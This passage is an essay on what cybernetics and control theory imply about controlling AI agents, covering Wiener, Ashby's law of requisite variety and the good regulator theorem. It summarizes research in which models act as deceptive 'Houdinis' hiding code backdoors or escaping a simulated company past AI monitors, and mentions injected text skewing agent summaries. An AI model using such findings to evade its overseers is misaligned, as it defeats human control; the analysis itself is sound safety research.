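# Limits from cybernetics and control theory on controlling artificial agents

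## What it means to regulate a system, and why agents are a hard case

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in a 1948 book. Control theory is a related field of engineering that uses mathematics to make systems such as aircraft, boilers and disk drives behave as their designers intend. Both fields mostly study what regulators can do, but each also has theorems about what no regulator can do, however well designed. Some people who worry about artificial agents (programs that pursue a task by choosing and taking their own actions) cite these theorems as reasons to expect that such agents will escape human control. Whether the theorems support that conclusion depends on their exact assumptions, and stating those requires a few terms.

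### The thermostat

A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome within acceptable bounds. In a heated house, the outcome is the room temperature, the regulator is the thermostat, and the regulated system is the furnace together with the house. Engineers call the regulator the controller and the regulated system the plant. A disturbance is any influence on the outcome that the regulator did not choose, such as a cold night or an open door. Regulation takes the goal as given, but control in a wider sense also includes the power to set the goal, which here is the temperature on the dial.

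A regulator can work in two ways. A householder could put a thermometer outside and run the furnace from a table that lists how much heat to supply at each outdoor temperature. This is feedforward, in which the regulator chooses its action from the disturbance, before the room has cooled. A thermostat uses feedback. It measures the temperature of the room itself and turns on the furnace when the reading falls below the setting. *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of lecture slides on chemical process control, compares the two methods. Feedforward needs a measurement of the disturbance and at least a crude model of how the outcome responds to it. Feedback needs very little knowledge of the process and works whatever the source of the disturbance, but it does nothing until the outcome has already gone wrong.

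Feedback joins the regulator and the regulated system in a closed loop, in which each affects the other. Engineers require a closed loop to be stable before anything else. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook, defines stability as bounded disturbances producing bounded errors. Some systems are unstable until a regulator acts on them. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of the Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over when its control is off. Feedback can also make a stable system unstable, as when a public-address system squeals because the microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeakers.

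### A first calculation

Suppose a cold spell would push the room d degrees away from its target if nothing acted against it. Let the regulator push back in proportion to the error it sees, by K degrees for every degree of error e that remains. (A household thermostat only switches on and off, so this is a slightly better device.) The number K is the gain. The error that remains is the disturbance less the correction:

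e = d − Ke, and therefore e = d/(1 + K).

With K = 9, a tenth of the disturbance remains, so a cold spell that would have cooled the room by 10 degrees cools it by 1. The formula does not include the cause of the cooling, so the regulator makes the same correction for wind as for an open door, without needing to distinguish them.

Feedback also reduces the effect of mistakes about the regulated system itself. *Feedback control systems*, a Stanford engineering lecture by Boyd, gives the example of heating a metal plate to 150°F in a room at 70°F. The designer believes that each watt of heating raises the plate by 1°F, and so supplies 80 watts. If the true figure is 0.9°F, the plate settles at 142°F, 8 degrees short. If feedback then adds 10 watts for every degree of error, the gain around the loop is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and by the same formula the shortfall drops to 0.8 of a degree, even though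 the designer's estimate is still wrong.

This is encouraging for anyone who has to regulate something they do not understand, and it should be weighed against the limits described later. But the regulator must at least know which way its own action pushes, since a heater wired backwards would drive the plate away from its target. The calculation also ignores time, because it compares only states in which everything has settled down.

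The sensor also has to be accurate. Boyd shows that the outcome takes on a share K/(1 + K) of any measurement error, which is nine tenths when K = 9. The plain feedforward heater avoids this problem because it has no sensor on the plate. High gain makes the outcome follow the reading, which may be a poor measure of what people care about. In the Pearson chapter's example, a thermostat in a living room with a roaring fire holds its setting perfectly while someone in the study freezes.

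### A person supervising a software agent

Suppose a software agent handles refund requests for a shop and can pay out money. The employee who supervises it wants the right customers to get refunds and the monthly total to stay near a budget. The employee is the regulator, and the regulated system is the agent together with its surroundings, namely the customers, the payment system and the shop's written policies. The surroundings count because a refund program that is harmless on its own can do harm if it is connected to the wrong bank account. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies cybernetics to the loss of control over AI, begins by arguing that safety is a property of a whole system.

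Disturbances include a wave of false claims or a change in the price list. The agent's own misreadings of policy also count, because the supervisor did not choose them either. The supervisor uses feedforward when writing instructions and a spending cap in advance, and feedback when reading a sample of decisions each evening and correcting the agent. Feedback lets the supervisor respond to a problem before knowing its cause. If refunds are running a fifth over budget, the supervisor can tighten the rules today and find out next week whether fraud or misreading caused the overrun.

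So far the thermostat carries over rather well. Wiener thought that with machines of a certain kind it would stop doing so.

### Wiener's argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960, *Science*) argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and that a machine therefore always remains open to human interference. His counterexample was a checkers program that recorded past games and adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position, such as pieces gained or mobility, to fit the games that were won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

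Wiener accepted that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but nothing guarantees that they will do so before the machine finishes its task. If they understand the task only after it is over, they can still criticize what the machine did, but too late for the criticism to be useful.

Wiener wrote that human action is itself feedback action, so a person who must prevent a disaster needs both a button that stops the machine and information about when to press it. He compared the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he doesn't sense where his limbs are. Ataxia can disable a person as thoroughly as paralysis. In the refund example, an employee who has full power to shut the agent down but receives its log a month late is in the patient's position.

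A machine does not have to be clever to cause this problem. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener held that the problem arises whenever two controllers act together on very different time scales, whichever is slower.

He concluded from this that if we start a machine we cannot usefully interrupt, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want. People now remember the article mostly for this conclusion. In the terms used above, losing timely feedback leaves only feedforward, which works only as well as the knowledge built into it allows.

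Wiener also offered an analogy, without a derivation, between machines and slaves. We want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and he recalled that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman owners. A Greek slave, however, had wishes of his own before he was bought, and a critic would dispute that a built machine must have any.

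The checkers example also supports Wiener's claim less than he suggested. He wrote that such programs "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. But the programmer wanted a program that won games, and he got one, even though he could not foresee its moves. Predicting what a regulated system will do is different from keeping its outcome within bounds, as the heated plate shows on a small scale.

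### Samuel's reply

The man the program beat, Arthur Samuel of IBM, published a refutation the same year. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie" (quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*), that it does not work by magic and has no will, and that, contrary to Wiener, "nothing comes out which has not been put in." In comments drafted two decades later on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later warnings "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and complained that people who followed Wiener were blaming the computer for human failings.

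I think Samuel's reply weakens part of Wiener's argument. If a machine has no will, it has no reason to work against its overseer, and the comparison with slaves loses its force. Samuel also had a point about blame, since the owner of the bottle factory chose the target. But Wiener's argument about timing still holds. Everything in the checkers program came from Samuel's code, the rules and the recorded games, yet he could not say in advance what it would play. Knowing that an output follows from the inputs does not help a supervisor who has no time to work out how. The argument assumes that machines are faster than people, and Samuel himself credited the computer with a million-fold speed advantage over the brain.

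### What a furnace does not do

Three things separate the refund agent from the furnace, and it helps to keep them apart because different theorems bear on each.

Nobody knows the agent's behaviour completely. An engineer can write down how a furnace responds to its valve, to within some error, but no such description exists for an agent that reads free text and picks among a great many actions. Control can still work when the designer's knowledge is incomplete, as the plate showed, but the plate's designer was wrong about only one number, and only by a tenth.

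The agent may act faster than its regulator. A thermostat can keep up with a house because it responds in minutes, while the house loses heat over hours. But the refund agent could pay a thousand claims between evening reviews. Control theorists have analyzed how such delays affect a closed loop, where a late correction can be worse than none.

Unlike a furnace, an agent may also change its behavior because it is being regulated. Wiener had already noted that tricks that beat a learning checkers program at an early stage might later stop working. Such changes don't require ill will. The Pearson chapter repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was ordered to keep a certain reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. Everyone got out just before the explosion. The worker was following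 the order as given, but the way he followed it meant that the reading no longer measured the temperature of the batch.

### Principled limits and practical difficulties

Each of these features might make an agent hard to regulate without making regulation impossible. A limit is principled if it holds for every possible regulator under stated assumptions. If a better sensor, a larger budget or a cleverer design would remove the obstacle, it is a practical difficulty. The thermostat by the fireplace is a practical difficulty because moving it would fix the problem.

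The error d/(1 + K) never reaches zero for any finite K, but this formula applies only to regulators that push in proportion to the present error. Engineers routinely add integral action, in which the regulator adds up the error over time and keeps pushing harder for as long as any remains. If the disturbance is constant and the loop stays stable, this brings the settled error to zero.

*Feedforward and Ratio Control* claims that perfect control by feedback is "theoretically impossible". This applies to every design, regardless of its gain or the quality of its electronics, because a regulator that acts only on deviations does nothing until one occurs. An unexpected disturbance must therefore move the outcome at least a little before any correction begins.

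Dropping the assumption can change it. The same slides describe a boiler in which sudden demand for steam upsets the water level. A regulator that measures the steam flow can adjust the water supply before the level moves, so the limit on pure feedback does not apply to it. But it faces another limit. If its correction takes some seconds longer to reach the outcome than the disturbance does, it would have to act that many seconds before its instruments detect the disturbance to cancel it perfectly. Only a forecast can overcome this limit, and sometimes one is available. Power station operators, for example, know the daily cycle of demand and raise steam ahead of it.

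A limit that holds in principle can also be too small to matter. The slides note that rough approximations to an unattainable ideal controller often work very well. Anyone who applies such a theorem to AI therefore needs to establish whether its assumptions hold for the agent and its overseer, and how much harm the limit leaves room for.

Some limits still allow a great deal of control. According to the Pearson chapter, a furnace must be able to produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day of the year. If it can't, and there is no other source of heat, the house will be cold that day whatever thermostat it has.

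## The law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety sets a minimum on how many different actions a regulator needs. A regulator with too few can fail, however powerful each action is. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, hoped that such theory would help doctors treat organisms of "fearful complexity". In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he derived the law from a game on a table of letters, using only school algebra. By "variety" he meant the number of distinguishable members of a set, such as the moves open to a player.

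### Ashby's game

Two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator), look at the same table. D picks a row. R sees the row and then picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is the target letter.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If the target is a, R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and wins every time. R could also force b every time, or c. So anyone who can tell R which letter to aim for gets that letter whatever D does. This is how good regulation makes control in the wider sense possible.

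In Ashby's next example, a table with five rows and four columns, R has more moves than before but less control over the outcome. R can always force a or d, but some rows contain no b, and c does not appear in the table.

### The bound and its proof

Ashby wanted a statement that would hold for every table of some broad type, so he considered tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. In such a table, if R keeps making the same move, every change in D's move changes the outcome.

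Suppose the table has r rows and c columns, and R chooses a column for each row in advance. Each outcome appears at most once in each column, so R can reach it from at most c rows. Since R's plan must cover all r rows, it produces at least r/c different outcomes.

With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes remain. R can reach this minimum if, for example, the disturbance raises a reading from 0 to any whole number from 1 to 12, and R can lower it by 0, 1 or 2. The no-repeat condition holds because subtracting the same amount from 12 different numbers leaves 12 different numbers. R can bring readings of 1, 2 and 3 to 1, readings of 4, 5 and 6 to 4, readings of 7, 8 and 9 to 7, and readings of 10, 11 and 12 to 10, which leaves four outcomes. To hold the reading at a single value, R would need 12 different responses.

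Ashby preferred to write varieties as logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

In base 2 the unit is the bit, the variety in a single yes-or-no choice. Here the disturbances have about 3.58 bits of variety and the responses about 1.58, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. Ashby summarized this as only "variety can destroy variety".

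The proof of the law does not depend on any facts about machines, so no new invention could overturn it. Ashby compared the law to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. But the law applies to a real regulator only if its situation can be described by a table of the right type, and the proof cannot establish that.

### Buffering

Many real tables do have repeats. A tortoise's shell turns a great many different blows into the same negligible disturbance, and the tortoise does not have to respond at all. Ashby extended the law to cover such cases. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, R can reach it from up to kc rows, and the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(kc). In logarithms:

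V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − log k.

With 12 disturbances, 3 responses and k = 2, the minimum number of outcomes falls from four to two. With k = 4 it falls to one, so three responses may be enough to hold the outcome constant.

People often quote the law in a stronger form, in which a regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Heylighen and Joslyn object, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, that this version ignores buffering and does not hold in general. They give the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still states the stronger form as a theorem for designers of AI agents, without the no-repeat condition or a term for buffering.

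### Who decides what counts as an outcome

In the example with 12 pushes, the remaining readings were 1, 4, 7 and 10. If R could instead push back by 0, 4 or 8, the four remaining readings would be 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two regulators are equally good by the law's measure, which counts only how many readings remain. But if the acceptable readings are 1 to 4, the regulator with the larger pushes always succeeds, while the other fails on half of the disturbances. Enough variety is therefore necessary but not sufficient for regulation, because the responses also have to be the right ones.

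Whoever applies the theory must decide which outcomes are acceptable. Ashby wrote that before discussing regulation, "we must know what is important and what is wanted". This choice also affects whether the no-repeat condition can hold. Suppose the supervisor of a refund agent labels each day "within budget" or "over budget". In a column of 12 rows, one of these labels must appear at least six times. In general, with m labels, some label appears at least r/m times in each column, so k is at least r/m and the bound r/(kc) is at most m/c. If the regulator has at least as many responses as there are labels, the law therefore does not rule out perfect regulation, however many disturbances there are.

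Different disturbances can also call for the same response. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr. A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs. B gin or brandy, and Mr. C red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs. B, so two drinks cover all three guests. The whisky adds variety but suits none of them. In the refund case, a fraudulent claim, a duplicate claim and a claim that the agent has misread might all call for holding the payment.

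These points make the regulator's task look easier than the popular version of the law suggests, but the game itself also favors the regulator, because R always knows D's move and responds before the outcome begins to form. Ashby acknowledged that this is often untrue. He gave the example of a railway signalman in fog, who knows that the fog has come but has trouble finding out where his trains are. An overseer who sees only some of an agent's actions, or sees them late, can do much worse than the bound. An agent that studies its regulator before moving reverses the order of play.

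### A button with two states

A stop button is a hard case for arguments from variety. It has two states, "run" and "stop", while the agent it controls may have a vast number. Suppose the agent can get into 1,000 distinguishable situations, and each outcome is a full record of what happened, including what the agent was doing if somebody stopped it. By the law, at least 500 different outcomes remain, but all of them may be harmless. If the only outcomes are instead "harm" and "no harm", and stopping leads to "no harm" in all 1,000 situations, the bound is uninformative.

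An overseer who always holds the stop button down needs no variety, but then the agent does no work. To keep the benefits, the overseer has to let the agent run in safe situations and stop it in harmful ones. Two responses are still enough for this, but the overseer now has to know which situations are harmful, and in Ashby's game R is given that knowledge. The choice between "run" and "stop" takes only one bit to transmit, however hard it is to get right. Wiener's overseer had all the responses he needed but no information about when to press the button.

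The button also works only if it stays connected and stopping is safe. A refund agent can safely stop at any moment, though this will annoy some customers. An agent that is halfway through moving a bank's records between databases, or is flying an aircraft, may do more harm by stopping than by going on. Its overseer needs other responses, such as undoing the transfer or landing the plane. An engineer can check these conditions for a particular agent without counting its states. An overseer can also get by with few responses by blocking some of the agent's actions in advance.

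### The argument that people lack the variety

Some people who worry about AI use the law to argue that humans will lose control of advanced systems. The argument has three premises:

1. A regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances that require different ones.
2. The behaviour of AI systems is a source of disturbances for their overseers, and its variety keeps growing.
3. The variety of human responses is fixed, or grows much more slowly, because people can only think so fast.

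It follows that human oversight fails once AI systems become complex enough, even if they are not hostile. If an AI is perfectly truthful, notices every problem and asks its human overseers whenever it is unsure, they will still fall behind if its questions multiply without limit. They can keep up only if the number of decisions that need a human stays roughly constant, if people find ways to think faster, or if they can tell the AI what they want once and for all.

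Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the argument to companies that run fleets of software agents. They write that the agents' variety grows combinatorially with the number of agents, the tools they can use and their autonomy, while human variety stays fixed, so that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". They support this with two inequalities. The one they present as the law in information terms is

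H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O).

Here H is entropy, a measure of variety that accounts for how likely each possibility is. A is the agents' behaviour, O is the overseers' behaviour, and H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the agents' behaviour that remains once we know the overseers' behaviour.

This inequality holds for every overseer, so it cannot show that oversight fails. Its right-hand side is the amount of information O gives about A, which cannot exceed H(O). If an overseer is asleep, his behaviour never varies, so H(O) is zero. His behaviour also reveals nothing about the agents, so H(A | O) equals H(A) and the right-hand side is zero too. The inequality therefore holds even though nobody is overseeing the agents.

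Their other inequality has more content:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents).

G is the gain that overseers get from tools such as automatic triage and summaries. Telukunta and colleagues want the inequality to hold at the busiest moment, and they would forbid deployment wherever it fails. They also present it as the engineering condition for meeting Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires oversight by people who can interpret, intervene and override. Unlike the entropy inequality, this one can be false. But it repeats the popular version of the law, which leaves out buffering. A person with a stop button has a variety of 2, and G is 1 without tools. The inequality then fails badly for an agent with 1,000 states, even when the button is all that anyone needs.

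A simple regulator can also handle a huge number of combinations of disturbances if it can deal with each disturbance separately. Ashby considered a water bath that faces three kinds of disturbance: a draught, sunshine, or a cold object dropped in. If 400 disturbances arrive over a year, there are 3^400 possible sequences, but a device with three responses can cope with all of them because it handles the disturbances one at a time. Similarly, if a hundred refund agents can each go wrong in three ways, a hundred copies of one simple checking program, one for each agent, can deal with all 3^100 combinations.

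Agents that affect one another can't be regulated separately, because the right response to one depends on what the others are doing. Ashby thought that if every variable in the world affected every other, regulation would be impossible and no organized life could persist. Telukunta and colleagues have a stronger argument here, because the number of pairs that might interact grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, from 45 pairs among 10 agents to 19,900 among 200. They describe a hypothetical case in which one agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records this in a shared store. Other agents read the record and start locking accounts, and the human staff receive thousands of individually plausible tickets.

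### What an agent can do and what it will do

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, separate intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. Their example is a heating system that could keep a room warm but whose configuration never lets it run at full power. They hold that Ashby's law concerns effective variety. (Their example is really about strength, since a heater with a hundred settings may still be too weak.)

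Both a supervisor and an agent may use less variety than they have available. A supervisor who is authorized to take forty different actions but approves every request has an effective variety of one. An agent that could send any message to anyone may in practice do only a few dozen kinds of thing, and on an ordinary day its supervisor has to deal only with those. But a supervisor who needs a guarantee against the worst case has to account for everything the agent could do.

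Chin and colleagues also point out that enforcing alignment between a system and its parts usually reduces the effective variety of the parts. A refund agent that may only approve a claim or refer it to a human will produce few surprises, but the human must handle every unusual case. Wang and colleagues instead treat the agent as the regulator and its task as the source of disturbances. Based on the law, they recommend giving agents more variety, through tools that combine flexibly and richer internal states. Such agents may well be better at their jobs but harder to supervise.

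### Measuring variety

One of Ashby's exercises shows how one could calculate whether a particular overseer falls short. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes from ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for 8 hours a day at 2 bits per letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's variety is 10 million bits a day, so he cannot achieve complete regulation. Real generals can still win battles, presumably because they don't need a different reply to every manoeuvre.

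Measured values for AI agents are much harder to find. Telukunta and colleagues tell companies to compute the peak variety of their agents but give no number for either side of their inequality. Wang and Chin also state the law without measurements.

The law is hard to apply to agents because it is unclear what to count. A raw count of possible messages does not establish that a human supervisor has less variety than an agent. An agent that writes messages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000^100 possible messages, or about 10^470, but a supervisor who types a hundred words in reply also has an enormous number. If we count only harm and no harm, the agent's variety is 2. The useful number is how many situations call for different responses, which depends on the job. A shop could estimate it for a refund agent by going through a few months of reviewed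 decisions and listing the different corrections that supervisors made. The list would probably miss rare failures, which may matter most.

### Amplifying the overseer

Ashby applied the law even to very unequal contests, without counting much. People commonly said that Hitler had total control over Germany, but Ashby wrote that, by the law, Hitler's power of regulation was "just 1 man-power, and no more". An obvious objection is that a dictator acts through ministries and police. Ashby's last two chapters discuss how a small regulator can manage a large system, and they contain most of the replies to the argument about AI.

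If the regulator cannot keep up, the people who depend on it can accept a wider range of outcomes, which Ashby called a "somewhat trivial" solution. They can also enlarge the regulator, for example by hiring more staff. Or they may discover that the disturbances have less variety than it seemed, because the disturbances are not independent. With the locked accounts, staff who treat thousands of tickets as thousands of problems cannot keep up, but if they notice the common cause, they only need to correct one record. Ashby thought that finding such a pattern is the only hope when neither the regulator nor the range of acceptable outcomes can change.

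When disturbances recur, a person can also build a machine to do the regulating. Ashby argued that the capacity of this machine "is not bounded by" that of its builder. He compared it to a crane, whose driver moves a lever with little effort while the engine lifts the load. The builder still needs variety to select a suitable machine from all the possible ones, but only has to select it once. Selection can also be fast. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10^73 in the visible universe. Someone who could ask one question per second, each halving the number of remaining atoms, would find it in just over four minutes.

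The method depends on true answers about very large groups. To use it, an AI overseer would need to be able to ask whether an agent misbehaves in any of a million situations and get a reliable answer.

The management theorist Stafford Beer turned Ashby's law into advice for organizations, as Telukunta and colleagues recount. Managers cope by attenuation and amplification. Attenuation cuts the variety that reaches them, for example through a report that lists only exceptions. Amplification extends the effect of their own decisions, as when software applies a spending rule to every payment. Beer also wanted an alarm channel for reporting severe trouble directly to the person in charge, bypassing the hierarchy.

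Attenuation discards information, so somebody has to decide what is safe to lose. A daily summary that omits the one unusual payment makes the day look normal. Telukunta and colleagues describe how malicious text in a document could take over the agent that reads it and then shape the summaries that human reviewers see. They also observe that G has to grow faster as agents become easier to deploy. Few people would propose supervising thousands of agents without tools, so the claim about "unaided" oversight matters less than how large G can become and whether overseers can trust the tools that provide it.

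### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested a form of amplification in which one AI model oversees another that is more capable. They did not measure variety. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini", and from the results they gave each model a rating in each role on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

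p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard wins 50 percent of the time against an opponent with the same rating in the game, and about 9 percent of the time against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They expected the game ratings to be flat among models too weak to play, rise steadily with general ability, and then level off where more intelligence no longer helps.

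A simple game illustrates Ashby's law. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who opens with 1 and then answers every move x with 5 − x passes through 6, 11 and 16 and always wins. The opponent has four options on each turn, so the player needs four replies, one for each. The same four replies beat all 256 possible sequences of opposing moves, so even a superintelligent opponent would lose.

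The four main games are harder. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, the Guard checks a program for a fault that the Houdini may have hidden. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping from a company.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted ratings to estimate how well a chain of overseers would do. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. The table gives their estimates for a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

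| Game | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games oversight fails about nine times in ten, and its estimated success rate falls as the target gets stronger. Still, the theoretical part of the study gives Ashby some support. When the game favours the Guard at equal ability, several small steps can succeed where one large step would probably fail, but extra steps don't help when it favours the Houdini. How much amplification is possible therefore depends on the task, and designers have some influence over this because they can look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the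 overseer a lot and the opponent little.

The percentages deserve less weight. The researchers ran only single steps and calculated the results for chains from fitted curves, assuming the steps are independent. They told the models to be deceptive, and models that had learned deception in training might behave differently. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working backdoors were no harder to spot. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind the models of late 2026.

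The chains that Engels and colleagues studied also differ from Ashby's crane. The crane's engine has no aims of its own, so the driver only has to watch the load. In the chains, the source of extra capability might itself be working against the overseer, so each link has to be checked before anyone relies on it. A later paper, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), addresses the same problem differently. It combines statistical calibration with methods for making agents act cautiously, to give formal guarantees while an agent is in use. The paper describes this approach as complementary to the work of Engels and colleagues, and does not retest their success rates on newer models.

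## Whether a good regulator must contain a model

The law of requisite variety concerns how many responses a regulator has. It doesn't explain how the regulator picks the right one, and the natural answer is that it has some model of what it regulates. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, published a paper that appeared to prove a model is necessary. Its title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", has since become a slogan. It suggests a pessimistic argument about AI, that nobody can regulate an advanced agent well because nobody can model one in full.

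The argument works only if "model" means the same thing in both premises, but even specialists use the word loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things researchers call "world models", and adds that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

### The theorem of 1970

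*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes regulation with five sets of events. D contains the disturbances, S the events in the regulated system, R the regulator's actions, Z all possible outcomes, and G the good outcomes. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, D includes the bird's angle of flight and the wind, S covers the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and G contains the events in which the shot hits. The state s of the system and the action r together determine the outcome z.

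A regulator is then a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It may be random. Conant and Ashby measured its success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes spread out. They chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves a lower H(Z). The set G plays no part in this definition.

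The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the system's state: r = h(s).

For the proof, suppose that an optimal regulator, in some state s, sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Overall, one of these outcomes is at least as common as the other. If the regulator takes the action leading to the more common outcome slightly more often in state s, the distribution of outcomes becomes more uneven, which always lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. If it still chooses at random among several such actions, it can always use one of them instead without changing H(Z). Conant and Ashby called the result the simplest optimal regulator. A regulator that keeps choosing at random is just as successful,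 so even by their account some optimal regulators are not models.

### What the "model" amounts to

Suppose a refund agent is in one of three equally likely states each day: it pays the right amounts, too much or too little. Its supervisor can leave the payouts alone, lower them, raise them or stop them.

| Agent's state | Leave | Lower | Raise | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | right | low | high | none |
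| Generous | high | right | very high | none |
| Stingy | low | very low | right | none |

A supervisor might leave an accurate agent alone, raise the payouts of a stingy one, and toss a coin to decide whether to leave a generous one alone or lower its payouts. The payouts are then right with probability 5/6 and high with probability 1/6, so their entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the supervisor always lowers the payouts of a generous agent, the entropy drops to zero. The "model" in the theorem is the resulting rule: leave an accurate agent alone, lower the payouts of a generous one, and raise those of a stingy one.

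The rule has three entries, while the table has twelve. Nobody could work out from the rule what would happen if the supervisor raised the payouts of a generous agent. Erdogan (2021), in *On Conant and Ashby's "Good Regulator Theorem"*, points out that in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, researchers call such a rule a policy and use "model" only for something that predicts the next state for every pair of state and action. Programs that learn a policy by trial and error, without a model in this sense, also satisfy the theorem.

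The last column of the table fits the slogan less well. A supervisor who stops the payouts every day always gets the outcome "none", with an entropy of zero. By the theorem's definitions, this supervisor is optimal and the rule "always stop" is a model of the agent, even though the rule would be the same for any other agent. Part of the problem is that entropy, like Ashby's count of outcomes, ignores which outcome occurs. Naming a target outcome fixes this, and Erdogan expects the theorem would still hold. But if a single action reaches the target from every state, the best rule is still a constant, and as Harwood argues in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), it makes little sense to regard a constant as a model.

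The mathematician John Baez criticized the theorem in a 2016 blog post. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, cites his complaints that its definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that the proof does not clearly establish the headline claim. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought that the title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematical paper. Conant and Ashby spent several pages on possible definitions and admitted that adjusting them could make almost any such title true. Yet they ended by claiming that the brain "must" model its environment and that there can no longer be any question about it. The table does not support a claim that strong.

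### What the regulator can see

In the proof, the regulator's action depends directly on s, the state of the system, so the regulator has to see that state. Wentworth objects that the paper first describes a regulator with less information and then, without saying so, proves its result for one with perfect information. The hard part of a supervisor's job is finding out each morning whether the agent is accurate, generous or stingy, and the proof assumes the supervisor already knows.

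Richard Kennaway, commenting on Harwood's post, objected that a room thermostat measures the outcome Z and has no sensor for the state S. The same is true of every regulator that senses the variable it controls, so Kennaway concluded that the theorem leaves out feedback control. Harwood replied that one can unroll the loop in time, so that the current temperature affects the next action, which affects the temperature a moment later. Kennaway answered that even in the unrolled diagram, the arrows run from each outcome to the next action, and none runs from the state to the action.

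Conant and Ashby thought they had covered this case, because a regulator that acts on errors still receives information about the disturbance, only later and through the system. They considered this method primitive. A cow has a centre in its brain that generates more heat when its blood cools, but they held that this acts only as a reserve. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because the skin has already sensed the cold.

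Kennaway seems to be right about the thermostat. The central step of the proof changes what the regulator does in one state. A thermostat can't do this if another state produces the same reading, because it must do the same thing in both. The claim that feedback is inferior also leaves out integral action.

The theorem describes the best regulators among those that see everything. It gives no result about how well a regulator can do when it sees less, so it doesn't support the conclusion another reader of Harwood's post drew about AI. That reader applied the theorem to the EU's regulators, whose information about AI development is partial, late and politically filtered, and inferred that they would probably always fall short of being good regulators.

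### A repaired theorem

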